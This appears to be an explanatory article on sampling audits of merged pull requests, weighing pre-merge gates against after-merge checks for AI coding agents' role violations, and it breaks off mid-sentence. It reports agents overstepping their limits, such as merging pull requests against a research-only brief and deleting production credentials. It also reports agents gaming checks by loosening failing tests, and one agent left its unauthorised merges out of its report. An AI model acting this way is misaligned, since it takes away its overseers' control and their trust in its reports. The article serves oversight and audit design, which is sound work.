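# Sampling audits of merged pull requests: when detecting AI agents' role violations can replace preventing them

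## Agent roles, role violations, and controls before and after merge

A sampling audit of merged pull requests is a periodic examination of a sample of the software changes that have already become part of a shared codebase. Auditors read the sampled changes together with the records of who did what, and look for cases where an AI agent acted outside the role its team had given it. An agent here is an AI system that carries out software tasks by itself, using tools such as a shell (a command line) and an account in the repository, which stores a project's code and its history. A check before the merge can instead stop such a change from entering the codebase. An organisation that runs many agents has to decide which violations need that check and which it can leave to the audit.

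The choice is pressing because agents merge changes faster than people can read them. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at one software company and found that the load per reviewer doubled, while the remaining human reviews were increasingly approvals without comment. As an extreme case, *Who Approved This?* (Manji, 2026) cites a figure from the AI developer Anthropic of over 30,000 merged changes a day.

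### From task to release

A person, or an agent that coordinates other agents, writes a brief for a task, such as fixing an error or adding a page. An agent then works on a branch, a separate line of the code where its edits affect nobody else. When it finishes, it opens a pull request, which is a proposed set of code changes with its description, reviews and test results. (The hosting platform GitLab calls this a merge request.) The platform runs automated tests on the proposed code, which is called continuous integration, or CI. A reviewer reads the change and either approves it or asks for revisions. Merging then makes the change part of a shared branch, usually called "main", from which everybody else starts their next piece of work. The organisation releases the shared code to its users immediately or weeks later.

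Manji, the technical lead of a London startup called Bashi AI, describes an ordinary change of this sort. A pull request that changed 922 lines and was marked as agents' work passed its required test. A script then updated the branch from main, a second account approved that final revision, the test passed again, and the merge followed 0.7 minutes later.

A team can place a control at each of these steps. Before the work begins, the brief states limits, and the permissions of the agent's account set limits that hold regardless of the brief. During the work, the platform can hold back single actions. GitLab's *How to govern agentic AI, MCPs, and AI code assistants* (2026) describes settings that let an agent use a given tool freely, require a person's approval first, or block the tool. At the pull request, tests and review can serve as a gate, a check that must pass before a merge, but only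 if someone has set the platform to refuse merges without them. Otherwise review is optional, and many changes are merged with no record of one. According to *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026), 61.38% of agents' pull requests in a set of popular repositories had no recorded review, although a maintainer can read a change without leaving a comment.

After a merge, the team can still run tests on the shared branch, audit a sample of the merged changes, or undo a change. Release is the team's last chance to keep a violation from reaching users, so the time it has to catch one before then depends on how often it releases. Bashi AI merged 772 pull requests into main in about twelve weeks but made only five releases to its production branch, so many changes waited for some time between merge and release. In a company that releases every merge immediately, there is no wait, and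 a violation is live for its whole exposure time (the time between its merge and its discovery).

### Roles and the separation of duties

A role is the set of actions and parts of the repository that a team assigns to an agent. In the usual division, a builder writes code in some part of the repository, a tester writes and runs the tests for it, a reviewer reads the result and approves or objects, and a merger carries out the merge. In practice, teams divide the work differently and use other names. At Bashi AI, "lane" agents each owned one feature or data task, a "project-management" agent reviewed changes and submitted approvals, an "orchestrator" wrote briefs and ran the merges, and short-lived "workers" did single bounded steps. All of these agents were sessions of Anthropic's Claude Code, and each one's role came mostly from the text of its brief.

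Some of this division is for convenience, since a narrow task is easier to describe. Separating author from approver has another purpose and a much longer history, in bookkeeping and office procedure. The Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA) is the international professional body for auditors who work inside organisations. Its guide *Information technology controls* (2022), a reissue of one from about 2005, explains that nobody should be able to create an error or irregularity and also authorise it or hide the evidence of it. With a separate approver, a mistake has to get past two judgements instead of one, and a deliberate misdeed needs an accomplice.

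Platform vendors now apply the rule to agents. GitLab (2026) advertises approval policies under which an agent cannot approve a change it wrote, and neither the agent nor the developer who prompted it can merge the change without a designated approver. Including the developer matters because one person can direct one agent to write a change and another to approve it. Manji notes that GitHub has a similar rule for its own coding agent: approval from the person who requested the work does not count towards the required reviews.

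Role separation can also limit what an agent may read. In *Benchmarking Coding Agents under Evolving Requirements* (2026), a team of agents helped build programming tasks for an evaluation. One role wrote the tests and another wrote the reference solution, both from the same approved specification. The test author could not see the reference code, its edits or its results. A tester who has seen the solution is liable to test what the code does instead of what the specification requires.

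GAO's *Federal Internal Control Standards* (2025), the US Congress's audit office's rulebook for federal agencies, states that segregation of duties cannot absolutely prevent people from overriding controls, because two or more of them may collude. With agents, the separation may fail even without collusion, because two sessions of one model, with similar briefs from the same person, can independently miss the same problem. The pull request will then show an author and an approver who agree.

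### Role violations and bugs

An agent commits a role violation when it acts outside its assigned role, even if the resulting code works.

*A builder edits files outside its folder.* GitLab's *AI-Assisted Development Playbook* includes a sample instruction file for agents with an "Off limits" section. It says agents may not modify the file that configures the automated tests without checking with the team, and may not touch the folder of scripts that alter the database's structure "unless explicitly asked". A builder assigned to create a new page has left its role if it also changes a database script, unless the task asked for that change. An examiner therefore needs the brief as well as the edited lines to decide whether the edit was a violation.

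*A tester weakens a test.* Suppose a tester may add tests and report failures, but may not lower what the existing tests require. When a test fails, the agent deletes it, marks it to be skipped, or alters the test command so that it always reports success. GitHub's *Agent pull requests are everywhere. Here’s how to review them* says some coding agents do these things when their changes fail the automated tests, and advises reviewers to block any change that weakens the tests without an explicit justification. This is worse than a stray edit because it can also let other faults through, both in the same change and in later ones.

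Manji recounts that on 19 August 2026, a worker agent at Bashi AI merged two pull requests and opened a new one to replace another, although its brief allowed it only to research and report back. The agent's report did not mention this, and the team learned of it from a routine query.

In all three cases the agent was able to do something that its role did not allow. Where permissions match the role exactly, an agent has to bypass a control before it can violate its role. Usually they match only roughly, because platforms grant permissions in broad bundles while briefs are specific, and most opportunities for role violations come from this mismatch. The mismatch is also hard to remove. Manji reports that even after the company had put a strict gate on its main branch, an agent could still merge an approved pull request when its brief forbade it, because the gate checked the change and its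 approval but not which agent issued the merge command.

A role violation differs from a bug, and either can occur without the other. A builder that repairs a genuine error in another team's folder has committed a violation, even though the tests pass and users are better off. A builder that stays in its own folder but writes a paginated list that drops the last item of every page has introduced a bug without violating its role. Bugs affect how the software behaves, so tests and user complaints can reveal them. When a forbidden act produces good code, there is no symptom to prompt anyone to investigate. To find a violation, an examiner has to compare what the agent did with what its brief asked for and what its role permitted.

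Ordinary measures of software quality are therefore poor evidence about role violations. A study by He and colleagues found that the rate of reverts (changes that undo an earlier change) stayed flat at their company even as human review decreased. That is somewhat reassuring about bugs, but it has little bearing on how often agents overstepped their roles, because developers mostly revert code that causes problems.

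A role violation matters even when the code is good. The team drew the boundary because it could not judge each such act in advance. An agent that crosses it harmlessly has shown that the boundary does not hold, and a later edit may be to the payment code. There is some case for excusing the builder who repaired the neighbour's error, and a sensible team might respond by widening the role.

### Preventive, detective and corrective controls

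Internal auditors have standard terms for these measures. The IIA's *Glossary Comparison* (2024) defines a control as any action that management, the board or others take to manage risk and make the organisation more likely to reach its objectives. The older guide on information technology sorts controls by function. Preventive controls keep errors, omissions or security incidents from occurring. Detective controls find "errors or incidents that elude preventive controls". Corrective controls fix problems that have been detected, for example by repairing a wrong entry, removing unauthorised users or recovering from a disaster. The State of New Jersey's *Strengthening New Jersey Agencies* (2026) still taught these three types to public bodies in June 2026.

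GAO distinguishes prevention from detection by whether the control acts before or after the unintended event. For agents' changes, that event could be either the forbidden edit or its merge. A gate that rejects a pull request because of a forbidden edit has, strictly, detected something the agent already did on its branch, but it prevents the edit from entering the shared code. The merge is the natural reference point here, and the controls are classified relative to it as follows.

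| Control | When it acts | What it covers | Type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gate | Before merge | Every change bound for a protected branch | Preventive |
| Full check | After merge | Every merged change, for violations that a program can recognise | Detective |
| After-merge audit | After merge, at intervals | A sample of merged changes, including violations that take judgement to recognise | Detective |
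| Revert, loss of a permission, look-back | After discovery | The violation found, its cause, and earlier changes that may share the cause | Corrective |

A full check is an automated test applied to every merged change. The same script can be a gate in one company and a full check in another, depending on whether it must pass before the merge. Bashi AI used both. Its main test suite had to pass before a merge, while a separate test of the rules on who may read which database rows ran only afterwards. The research-only agent doesn't fit this scheme well, because the merge itself was the violation. A gate that tests code and approvals lets such a merge through. Preventing it would require giving the agent an account without permission to merge.

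GAO does not treat correction as a separate type of control. Under its standards, a detective control must discover an event and correct it in time, and its effectiveness depends on how promptly the correction comes. This view is more useful for an after-merge audit, because finding violations does not control them if nobody repairs them. GAO also distinguishes correcting the event from correcting the process deficiency that led to it. In the case of the weakened test, restoring the test corrects the event, and removing the tester's ability to edit it corrects the deficiency.

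Under the same standards, managers should consider preventive controls first, because they are generally the most cost-efficient, and detective controls next. Leaving a violation for the audit to catch therefore departs from the default and needs a reason. GAO wrote with fraud and improper payments in mind, where lost money can be hard to recover, and many code changes are easier to undo. GAO also credits detection with deterring people who might commit fraud, since they could be discovered, but this benefit may not carry over to agents. An agent that starts each session from a fresh brief may have no information about last month's audit, so it would be rash to count on deterrence.

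### The running example

One invented organisation serves as the example from here on. Its figures are illustrative. Agents there merge 1,200 pull requests a month, and those 1,200 make up the population, the complete list of merged changes from which examiners draw a sample. Each month they audit 60. Three quantities describe the situation:

- *p*, the violation rate, is the share of merged changes that contain a role violation. Nobody knows it, and the audit is a way to learn about it.
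- *f*, the sampling fraction, is the share of the population that the examiners audit: 60 / 1,200 = 0.05, or 5%.
- *s*, the sensitivity, is the probability that an examiner notices a violation in a change that contains one. Here it is 0.6, so examiners miss four in ten of the violations in front of them.

The audit finds a violation only if the change falls into the sample and the examiner notices what is wrong with it. If the sample is random, the probability of both is *f* × *s* = 0.05 × 0.6 = 0.03. Suppose, for illustration, that *p* were 1%. Twelve of the month's 1,200 changes would then contain a violation. On average, 0.6 of them would land in the sample and examiners would notice 0.36, or roughly one every three months. A gate that examined all 1,200 changes with the same sensitivity would stop about seven of the twelve each month. The audit therefore does very little as a filter.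 The case for it has to rest on what the organisation can learn about *p* from 60 examined changes, and on what it does with the occasional violation it finds.

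## Writing testable rules for each agent, and how often agents break them

"The test agent only writes tests" is a typical role description, but two careful auditors can disagree about what it forbids. Suppose the test agent corrects a misspelt name in the billing code because the mistake stops its new test from running. One auditor records a violation, while the other considers the correction part of writing the test. They could also disagree about deleting an obsolete test or installing a testing library. The number of violations they report would then depend partly on who examined which change.

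Many teams already have written rules to start from. *What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents* (2026) is a census of AGENTS.md and CLAUDE.md files, which coding agents load as standing instructions. It found at least one rule in 98.2% of the instruction sets, and rules about the agent's own behaviour in 79.3% of repositories. On average, about half of the statements were rules and the rest were descriptions and references, so a team has to extract the rules and make them precise before an audit can use them.

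### What makes a rule testable

Voria, Kashiwa and colleagues (2026), in *Do They Do as They Are Told?*, sorted the instructions in 621 versions of such files by three criteria. An instruction is explicit if the file states it directly rather than implying it through an example. It is actionable if it describes a concrete action that an agent can take while changing software. It is observable if a reader can check compliance from the files that the agent produced, without guessing at its reasoning. The instruction "Write good tests", for example, fails at least the observability criterion.

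The observability criterion is stricter than an audit requires. Voria and colleagues worked from commits (saved sets of edits), so they excluded every instruction that they could check only with a record of the commands an agent ran. A team that keeps such records can also write rules about commands, as long as each rule specifies which record will show whether the agent followed it.

Truong, Goh and colleagues (2026) describe a fuller method in *Correct Code, Broken Contributions?*. They turned the contributor documentation of 12 open-source projects into 823 rules that a program can check. They split sentences until each rule held a single obligation, then gave each rule a precondition, which states when it applies, and a post-condition, which states what must hold when it does. They also quoted any nearby text that granted an exception, because a clause on its own often does not show whether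 it is binding. They left out 166 rules that were only recommendations. Where two statements of the same obligation conflicted, they used the stricter one.

A rule's precondition determines which changes the auditors count when they measure how often agents break it. Suppose 10 of 60 sampled changes edit an existing test, and 2 of those 10 break a rule about existing tests. The violation rate for that rule is 2 of 10, because the rule didn't apply to the other 50 changes. In the overall violation rate *p*, the same violations count as 2 of 60. A report should give both figures, because agents can break a rule every time it applies and still add little to *p* if the rule rarely applies.

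A rule also has to identify the act it governs. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) borrows four elements from an access-control model by the US standards institute NIST: the action, the object it affects, the environment (a development copy or a live system) and the subject, meaning whoever acts. The paper's experiments hold the subject constant, but a role rule must specify it, because the same merge may be allowed for one agent and forbidden for another.

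### The tester's role in full

The invented organisation could replace its one-line description of the tester with the six rules below. The folder name is illustrative.

| Rule | Applies to | Deciding record | Exception |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Permitted paths: the tester adds, edits and deletes files only under `tests/` | Every pull request by the tester | List of changed files | The brief names the other file by its full path |
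| 2. Permitted edits: the tester does not delete, skip or loosen an existing test | Changes to existing tests | Changed lines | The brief names the test and the change in the specification that made it obsolete |
| 3. Permitted actions on the platform: the tester opens pull requests and comments, but does not approve, merge or change settings | All its work | Platform's event record | None |
| 4. Permitted reads and commands: the tester runs commands only in its own test container and opens no credential files | All its work | Session log | None |
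| 5. Required approval: a person from the team that owns the code approves the final revision | Changes to existing tests | Platform's event record | None |
| 6. Required disclosure: the description lists every existing test that the tester altered and every test it could not run | Pull requests where either occurred | Description, compared with the changed lines and the session log | None |

The team still needs to define "loosen". It might say that an agent loosens a test when it removes an assertion (a statement of what must be true), widens the range of accepted results, or changes the test command so that failures no longer show.

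Editing the misspelt name in the billing code violates rule 1 unless the brief named that file. A team that finds this too strict should change the rule for later work rather than let each auditor decide whether to excuse the edit.

Exceptions cause the most trouble when they aren't written down. GitLab's sample instruction file, described earlier, forbids certain edits "unless explicitly asked", which leaves open who may ask and where an auditor would find the request. Here, an exception counts only if it was in the brief before the agent acted. If a manager later says the edit was fine, that may affect the response to the violation, but the audit still counts the violation.

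The team should write example cases for each rule before using it. Truong and colleagues wrote up to three kinds for each of theirs: one that satisfies the rule, one that breaks it and one to which it does not apply. Such cases expose gaps in the rules. For example, if the tester moves a test to another file, the changed lines show a deletion and an addition, and an auditor who reads rule 2 literally would find a breach. The team therefore adds that a test moved with its assertions unchanged does not count as deleted. It also has to limit the tester's responsibility to lines that the tester changed, or an auditor may blame the tester for a weak test that was already there.

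Then two people should apply the rules separately to the same changes. Two engineers who independently reviewed 150 of Truong and colleagues' checking programs agreed on 94.0% of verdicts. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by luck, was only 0.72:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Putting 0.94 and 0.72 into the formula gives a chance agreement of about 0.79. The engineers accepted most of the programs, so they would often have agreed without reading them. The problem is worse for auditors, because two people who mark every change as clean agree perfectly and may both be wrong. The trial set should therefore include many borderline cases and known violations.

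Some rules will always need judgement. Of the 823 checks, 529 were approximate because the documentation was partly open to interpretation. In the tester's role, a program can decide rule 1 almost completely once the brief lists the rule's exceptions in a fixed format, but a person has to recognise a change that loosens a test in an unusual way.

### Where each violation leaves a trace

A merged pull request shows the net change to the repository's files, and the platform's event record shows who opened, approved and merged it. The commands an agent ran while working on it appear only in the agent's session log, if anyone kept one.

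| Violation | Where the trace appears |
|---|---|
| Edit outside the permitted paths | Diff (the changed lines and files) |
| Existing test deleted, skipped or loosened | Diff |
| Approval, merge or change of settings by an agent without that right | Platform's event record |
| Required approval missing, or given only to an earlier revision | Platform's event record |
| Required disclosure missing | Pull request description, checked against the diff or the session log |
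| Required step skipped, such as running tests before committing | Session log only |
| Forbidden read, such as opening a credentials file | Session log only |
| Package installed or setting changed on the agent's machine | Session log only, unless a tracked file changed too |
| Data deleted, or a command run, on a system outside the repository | Session log only, as far as the agent's own records go; the other system may keep its own |
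| Act through a channel that nobody records | Nowhere |

A merged pull request doesn't show forbidden reads, deleted data or commands run elsewhere. Reading a file doesn't change it, so the read doesn't appear in the diff. If an agent wipes a customer table while writing a correct invoice page, the pull request shows only the invoice page. It also omits changes to files on the agent's machine that the repository doesn't track, and teams often keep credentials in such files so that they stay out of the history.

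Even a session log can miss some of an agent's actions. Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Overeager Coding Agents*, first considered recording only shell commands. That would have missed agents' use of their built-in tools for reading, searching and editing files, which never go through the shell. So they also recorded each product's own event stream and copied the file system before and after every run. Their set-up could still miss a write to a remote service if the network logger did not capture it. Such a write belongs in the table's last row.

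Many rule violations fall in the lower half of the table. Truong and colleagues examined the final contributions and the recorded steps of agents that had solved their programming tasks. They found 50.3% of the violations in the steps, although they checked only 73 of the 823 rules against the steps. One likely reason is that a rule about running the tests applies to almost every task, while a rule about a special kind of documentation rarely does.

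An organisation that audits only diffs and event records should limit its conclusions to violations that leave a trace in them. A clean sample does not show whether agents followed rule 4. Event records can also name the wrong actor or none, a problem covered in the section on building the record.

### Measured rates of boundary violations

Three benchmarks from 2026 measured how often agents overstep on harmless requests. All three ran the agents in test environments.

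*SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (Do, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) contains about 7,400 samples built from 115 real repositories. The agent's small task in each sample is to complete a function, move or delete a file, or run or test existing code. The evaluation checks for 11 kinds of misbehaviour, mostly by comparing the files with their originals. A language model reads the execution log to detect changes to the environment, such as installing packages that the task did not need. Its verdicts matched human labels in 92.5% of 200 sampled cases.

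These two measures are close to role violations:

| Agent and measure | Writing code | Moving and deleting files | Running and testing code |
|---|---|---|---|
| smolagents: unrelated files modified | 0% | 1.0–5.0% | 0–11.0% |
| smolagents: environment changed | 0–0.5% | 1.0–8.5% | 2.5–11.0% |
| OpenHands: unrelated files modified | 0.2–3.2% | 2.0–21.5% | 0–30.0% |
| OpenHands: environment changed | 3.2–10.0% | 10.0–15.5% | 3.5–53.0% |
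| Agno: unrelated files modified | 0–0.2% | 0–13.5% | 0–2.0% |
| Agno: environment changed | 0.2–2.8% | 1.5–4.5% | 0.5–5.0% |
| Claude Code: unrelated files modified | 1.0% | 8.0% | 8.5% |
| Claude Code: environment changed | 9.8% | 11.0% | 28.0% |

The ranges cover GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-Coder-30B. Claude Code ran only with Claude Sonnet 4.5. All four models date from 2025, so the absolute figures describe an older generation. The differences between agents may last longer. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, OpenHands changed the environment in 53% of running and testing tasks, smolagents in 11% and Agno in 5%. Do and colleagues trace many of OpenHands' stray edits to a file tool that combines reading with writing, so the agent can write even during tasks that only require reading.

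The benchmark's highest rate of "File Read" errors, 98.5%, is of little use for measuring role violations because it combines reading too little with reading too much. Do and colleagues attribute these errors mainly to agents skipping files they needed, which doesn't break a role boundary.

The same group built CODE-KIT, which gives an agent written guidelines and narrower tools, such as one that can edit only a single function. A second model selects the rules and tools for each task. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, the average misbehaviour rate fell from 12.77% to 6.11% in smolagents and from 18.19% to 12.31% in OpenHands. Written permission rules alone changed the averages only slightly, to 13.02% and 17.04%. These averages also include syntax errors and failed tasks, and the results for boundary violations were more mixed. In OpenHands, the rate of edits to unrelated files fell from 15.22% to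 10.11% with the full kit, and the written rules alone did nearly as well, at 10.67%. In smolagents, the rate of environment changes rose slightly under the kit, from 6.50% to 7.39%. OpenHands agents could bypass the narrow tools because the ordinary editor and shell remained available.

Qu and colleagues studied agents that finish a task and then do more than the user authorised. In one scenario, a user asks an agent to tidy a folder that holds some rubbish and the only copy of the production credentials. A cautious agent would delete the rubbish and ask about the rest, but Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.6 deleted everything. The benchmark has 500 such scenarios and about 7,500 runs across Claude Code, OpenHands, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI. The six models were GLM-4.6, MiniMax-M2.7, Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.3-Codex, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash. GLM-4.6 and the two Gemini models are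 from 2025, and the Claude and GPT models have newer successors.

The benchmark's best-known result comes from a smaller experiment with 76 scenarios, each in two versions that differed only in whether they explicitly stated what the user had authorised. Without that statement, the share of Claude Code runs with an unauthorised action rose from 0.0% to 17.1% with GLM-4.6, from 3.9% to 21.1% with MiniMax-M2.7 and from 3.9% to 15.8% with Claude Sonnet 4.6.

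This supports writing the role's limits into every brief, but 17 points is too much to expect in general. Qu and colleagues chose the 76 scenarios by hand and call the effect an upper bound. In the 500-scenario set, which also varied the files, the distractions and the style of the request, the effect for GLM-4.6 shrank to 2.6 points. The choice of agent product mattered more. Claude Sonnet 4.6 overstepped in 27.7% of runs inside Claude Code and in 1.1% inside OpenHands, which tends to stop and ask. All these rates may be somewhat high, since human annotators upheld only 19 of the 25 violations the automatic judge flagged in a sample of 50 runs.

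Ji and colleagues studied a different cause, vague requests. Their benchmark, UnderSpecBench, contains 69 kinds of operations tasks, such as deleting stale branches or rolling back a release. Each is worded in 32 ways, for a total of 2,208 prompts, while the environment and the correct action stay the same. The wordings differ in how clearly they state the action, how precisely they identify the target and how far a mistake could spread. The study tested OpenCode with Claude Haiku 4.5, Codex-5.1-mini and DeepSeek V4. It also tested Claude Code with Haiku and Codex with Codex-5.1-mini. Haiku 4.5 and Codex-5.1-mini are from 2025, and DeepSeek V4 is from 2026.

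Depending on the configuration, agents acted on a wrong object or went beyond the necessary scope in 27.0% to 46.3% of all runs. The abstract gives a higher range, 55.8% to 67.8%, because it counts only runs in which the agent acted. How precisely the request identified its target made the largest difference. When the request named a unique object, agents touched a wrong one in 9.6% of the runs in which they acted, and this rose to 75.1% with the vaguest references ("the old one"). Signs that a mistake would spread further hardly changed how often agents acted (65.5% of runs against 64.0%).

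Vague briefs are a problem for auditors too. If the brief says "remove the old fixture" and three fixtures fit, an auditor can't tell whether the agent deleted the right one. A further problem for pull request audits is that agents exceeded their scope most often in infrastructure work (77.2%) and in deployment and traffic control (59.8%), where much of the damage would never appear in a diff.

The closest evidence for newer models comes from Truong and colleagues, who tested GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.7 Flash, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Kimi K2.5, all from 2026. These agents broke 43.1% of the applicable rules when told where to find a project's documentation, and about 34% when given the extracted rules in a file. Most of those rules concern documentation, style and tests, and breaking them is usually less serious than leaving a role. Agents complied least with rules on AI-assisted contributions,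 many of which require disclosure. Compliance with these rules was 15.3% and 20.6% in the two agent frameworks, so a team that writes something like rule 6 should expect agents to break it.

Smaller and gentler tests give much lower rates. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026) tested three agents on four boundaries they were forbidden to cross, including a refused network address and a destructive shortcut. With a neutral instruction file and no technical barrier, the agents crossed a boundary in 4 of 60 runs.

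In 2025, Cemri and colleagues published MAST, a taxonomy of 14 ways in which multi-agent systems fail, which counts role violations as a separate class. According to *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026), it covers 1,642 recorded runs from seven frameworks, labeled by a language model. *LumiMAS* (2025) explains the class, "disobey role specification", as departure from assigned responsibilities or confusion between roles. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) lists this class at 1.5%, but presents the figure as the prevalence in its own runs, and *Maat* (2026) warns that MAST's percentages changed between revisions. The listed figures also appear to be shares of all failures, since the six classes under one heading add up to that heading's total of 32.3%. The 1.5% is therefore best treated as a historical figure, not as the share of runs in which an agent left its role.

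### Why a benchmark rate is not the violation rate of a repository

These percentages are unreliable as values of *p*, because two of Qu and colleagues' figures for the same model give very different results for the invented organisation. At 27.7%, its 1,200 merged changes a month would include about 332 violations. Its examiners, who notice 60% of the violations in the changes they check, would find about ten in a monthly sample of 60 changes. At 1.1%, there would be about 13 violations a month, and the examiners would find one roughly every two and a half months.

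Either figure would be right only by luck. The benchmarks count runs, while *p* is a share of merged changes. Tests and reviewers stop some bad changes before the merge, and one pull request may contain the work of several sessions. Benchmark designers also choose tasks that invite the error. Qu and colleagues included a scenario only if a scripted overeager run set off traps that a scripted cautious run avoided. In UnderSpecBench, 31 of the 32 wordings differ from the fully explicit request. Most tasks in an ordinary repository, such as adding a column to a report, contain no such trap.

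Tests can also underestimate how often agents break rules, because a test container lacks the old credentials, shared services and half-finished work of other agents that surround a real task. Permissions differ too. An agent whose account cannot merge will not merge, however often it did so in a test. Ji and colleagues present their results as a stress test of agents running without confirmation, and warn against using them to predict incidents in settings where people approve actions.

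Field data are closer to *p*, but an average over all the rules can hide large differences between them. In 6,541 agent-made commits from 268 repositories, Voria and colleagues found that agents followed instructions more often than not, but that they followed some consistently and others essentially never. If the tester always breaks rule 6 and never breaks rule 1, a combined rate won't show the team that it needs to rewrite or enforce rule 6. The combined rate would also change whenever the team added a rule, even if the agents' behaviour stayed the same.

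Benchmark results are more useful for deciding what to specify and what to record. They give a team good reason to have rules on unrelated files, environment changes and clean-up work, to name exact targets in its briefs, and to keep session logs. A team could also check for changes in behavior by running the same test tasks, under its own permissions, before and after it switches to a new model or agent product. If the violation rate on those tasks rose from 2% to 10%, the team still would not know the new *p*, but it would have good reason to distrust audit results from before the switch.

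## Deciding which violations may be left to detection after merge

A team should choose between a gate and an after-merge audit separately for each class of violation, because a single agent can commit violations that do very different amounts of harm. The violation rate alone isn't enough to decide. If 1% of merged changes contain an unrequested edit to an internal help page, the company can wait for the monthly audit, but it can't wait if 1% contain a working password.

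### Five questions for each class of violation

The team asks these questions in order:

1. Can a machine rule block the violation cheaply? If yes, block it before the merge and stop here.
2. Can the team undo the harm? If no, prevent the violation.
3. Does the harm grow slowly compared with the exposure time? If no, prevent it.
4. Does the violation leave a trace that an auditor can read? If no, prevent it, or start keeping the missing record.
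5. Will someone act on the findings? If no, prevent it, or appoint that person first.

Machine rules come first because they take little effort to apply and treat every change alike. AWS's *Balancing speed and safety*, guidance on coding agents from Amazon's cloud-computing business, recommends deterministic automated checks wherever a team can express the condition as a rule. Examples include a list of permitted folders and a scanner that recognises the format of an access key. A team can also prevent an agent from merging, without needing a check, by giving its account no merge permission. False alarms count against a rule. If it blocks fifty legitimate changes for every real violation, developers will look for a way around it, a danger that AWS also mentions.

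The same program could check every pull request after the merge, but running it earlier prevents the harm a violation would do before it is discovered. Very large organisations may have to check after the merge. According to @IT, a Japanese technology site that summarised a post Anthropic published on 13 October 2026, average daily merges at the company rose from about 2,500 in May to more than 30,000 in September. At that volume, a queue that locks the whole repository for each merge no longer works, so Anthropic concentrates its automated tests between merge and deployment. It can do this because a faulty change still has to pass those tests before anybody runs it.

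A revert restores only the code, but teams tend to assume that it also undoes the harm. To check whether it would, a team can imagine reverting the change a minute after the merge and list what would still be wrong. For an edit to a help page, the list would be empty. If an agent put an access key into a public repository, a stranger may already have copied it, and the key would also remain in the repository's history.

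Teams can make more harm reversible by design. Wang (2026), in *How the Claude Code team does code review*, reports that Anthropic's developers usually put new behaviour behind a flag, a switch that turns a feature off without a new release, and give it to the company's employees first. The monitoring company Honeycomb doubled its merges on peak days with the help of coding agents. Honeycomb's *30 to 70 PRs a Day* credits flags, barriers between components and narrow access rights for the absence of any spectacular failure caused by AI. A class of violation that needs a gate today may not need one once such measures are in place.

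Exposure time matters because an audit is slow and misses most violations. In the invented organisation, a violation can wait up to a month for the audit, which misses 97 of every 100. So the team should ask how much harm a violation would do in a month, and how much it would do if nobody ever found it. A clumsy sentence in a help page does the same harm in either case, but an unapproved software package becomes harder to remove as other code comes to depend on it.

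The fourth question rules out violations that only a session log can show, unless the team keeps these logs and gives them to its auditors.

Finally, the organisation needs someone with the authority to revert a change and withdraw an agent's permission, and the time to search earlier changes for the same fault. The Claude Code team watches its rates of reverts and incidents but, according to @IT's summary of Wang's post, has no circuit breaker that would tighten approvals automatically when those rates rise. Its engineers want one before they let more changes merge without a person involved. Until they have it, someone has to notice the rise and decide to respond.

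### Classes that fail and classes that pass

| Class of violation | Can a cheap rule block it? | What remains after an immediate revert | Where it belongs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secret published in a commit | Yes, for known formats | Copies that others have made | Gate |
| Release to users | Yes, by withholding the permission | Copies that users have installed | Permissions |
| Change to permissions or build settings | A rule can hold it for a person's approval | Anything done with the wider access | Gate |
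| Data deleted on a live system | Yes, by withholding credentials | The loss, unless a backup works | Permissions |
| Existing test loosened | Only the obvious cases, such as deletion | Little, if nothing else has merged since | Gate for deletions, audit for the rest |
| Unrequested edit to internal documentation, in a permitted folder | No, because it depends on the brief | Nothing | Audit |
| Unrequested tidying of code in the agent's own folder | No, for the same reason | Nothing | Audit |
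| Missing disclosure in the description | Partly | A reader may have relied on it | Audit |

A gate on pull requests would not stop an agent from deleting something on a live system, because the agent can do that before it proposes any code. The only way to prevent such a deletion is to withhold credentials for that system from the agent.

Even small permission changes deserve caution, because an agent that changes one line in a build file may give itself, or another agent, the ability to commit every other violation in the table. Some of those violations would leave no trace in the repository, so an auditor who found the line a month later could not tell what the agents had done with the new permissions.

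The loosened test is a borderline case. Its harm depends on what the test protected and whether a later change breaks that behavior, which nobody knows at the time of the merge. A team could reasonably put the tests for payments and logins behind a gate and leave the rest to the audit. Documentation needs a similar division if customers follow it. A wrong command in a public installation guide can destroy a customer's data, and reverting the page won't restore it.

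### Comparing the costs per merged change

For the classes in between, the team can compare expected costs. Two formulas give the average cost per merged change for one class of violation:

Gate: g + p(1 − k)H

Audit: f·a + p[f·s·h + (1 − f·s)H]

Here *g* is the cost of one gate review, and *a* is the cost of one audit. The gate catches a share *k* of the violations. A violation does harm *h* if the audit finds it and *H* otherwise. As before, *p* is the violation rate, *f* is the sampling fraction and *s* is the examiner's sensitivity.

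Under the gate, the company pays to review every change and bears the full harm of the violations the review misses. Under the audit, it pays to examine only a sample of changes. A share *f·s* of the violations does the smaller harm *h*, and the rest do the full harm *H*.

Suppose a gate review costs $25 and an audit costs $50, because an auditor also reads the brief and the logs. The gate catches 70% of violations, and *p* is 1% for each class. The sampling fraction is still 5% and the sensitivity is still 60%. All figures are illustrative.

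| | Stray documentation edit | Changed build permission |
|---|---|---|
| Harm if the audit finds it (*h*) | $50 | $5,000 |
| Harm if it does not (*H*) | $200 | $50,000 |
| Cost with the gate | $25 + 0.01 × 0.3 × $200 = $25.60 | $25 + 0.01 × 0.3 × $50,000 = $175 |
| Cost with the audit | $2.50 + 0.01 × (0.03 × $50 + 0.97 × $200) = $4.46 | $2.50 + 0.01 × (0.03 × $5,000 + 0.97 × $50,000) = $489 |

The audit is much cheaper than the gate for the documentation edit, but the gate is much cheaper for the build permission. Over 1,200 merged changes, the wrong choice would cost about $25,000 a month for the documentation edit and about $377,000 a month for the build permission.

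For documentation edits, having no control at all would be cheaper than the audit. The expected cost would be p·H, or $2.00 per merged change, compared with $4.46 under the audit, which costs $2.50 to run and avoids four and a half cents of harm. The audit is cheaper than the gate, but both cost more than they save on this class. Auditing documentation edits is therefore worth the money only if the company uses the results, which show how often its agents leave their roles and can help it find causes that might also produce worse violations.

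Rearranging the formulas shows what decides the matter. The gate is the cheaper control when

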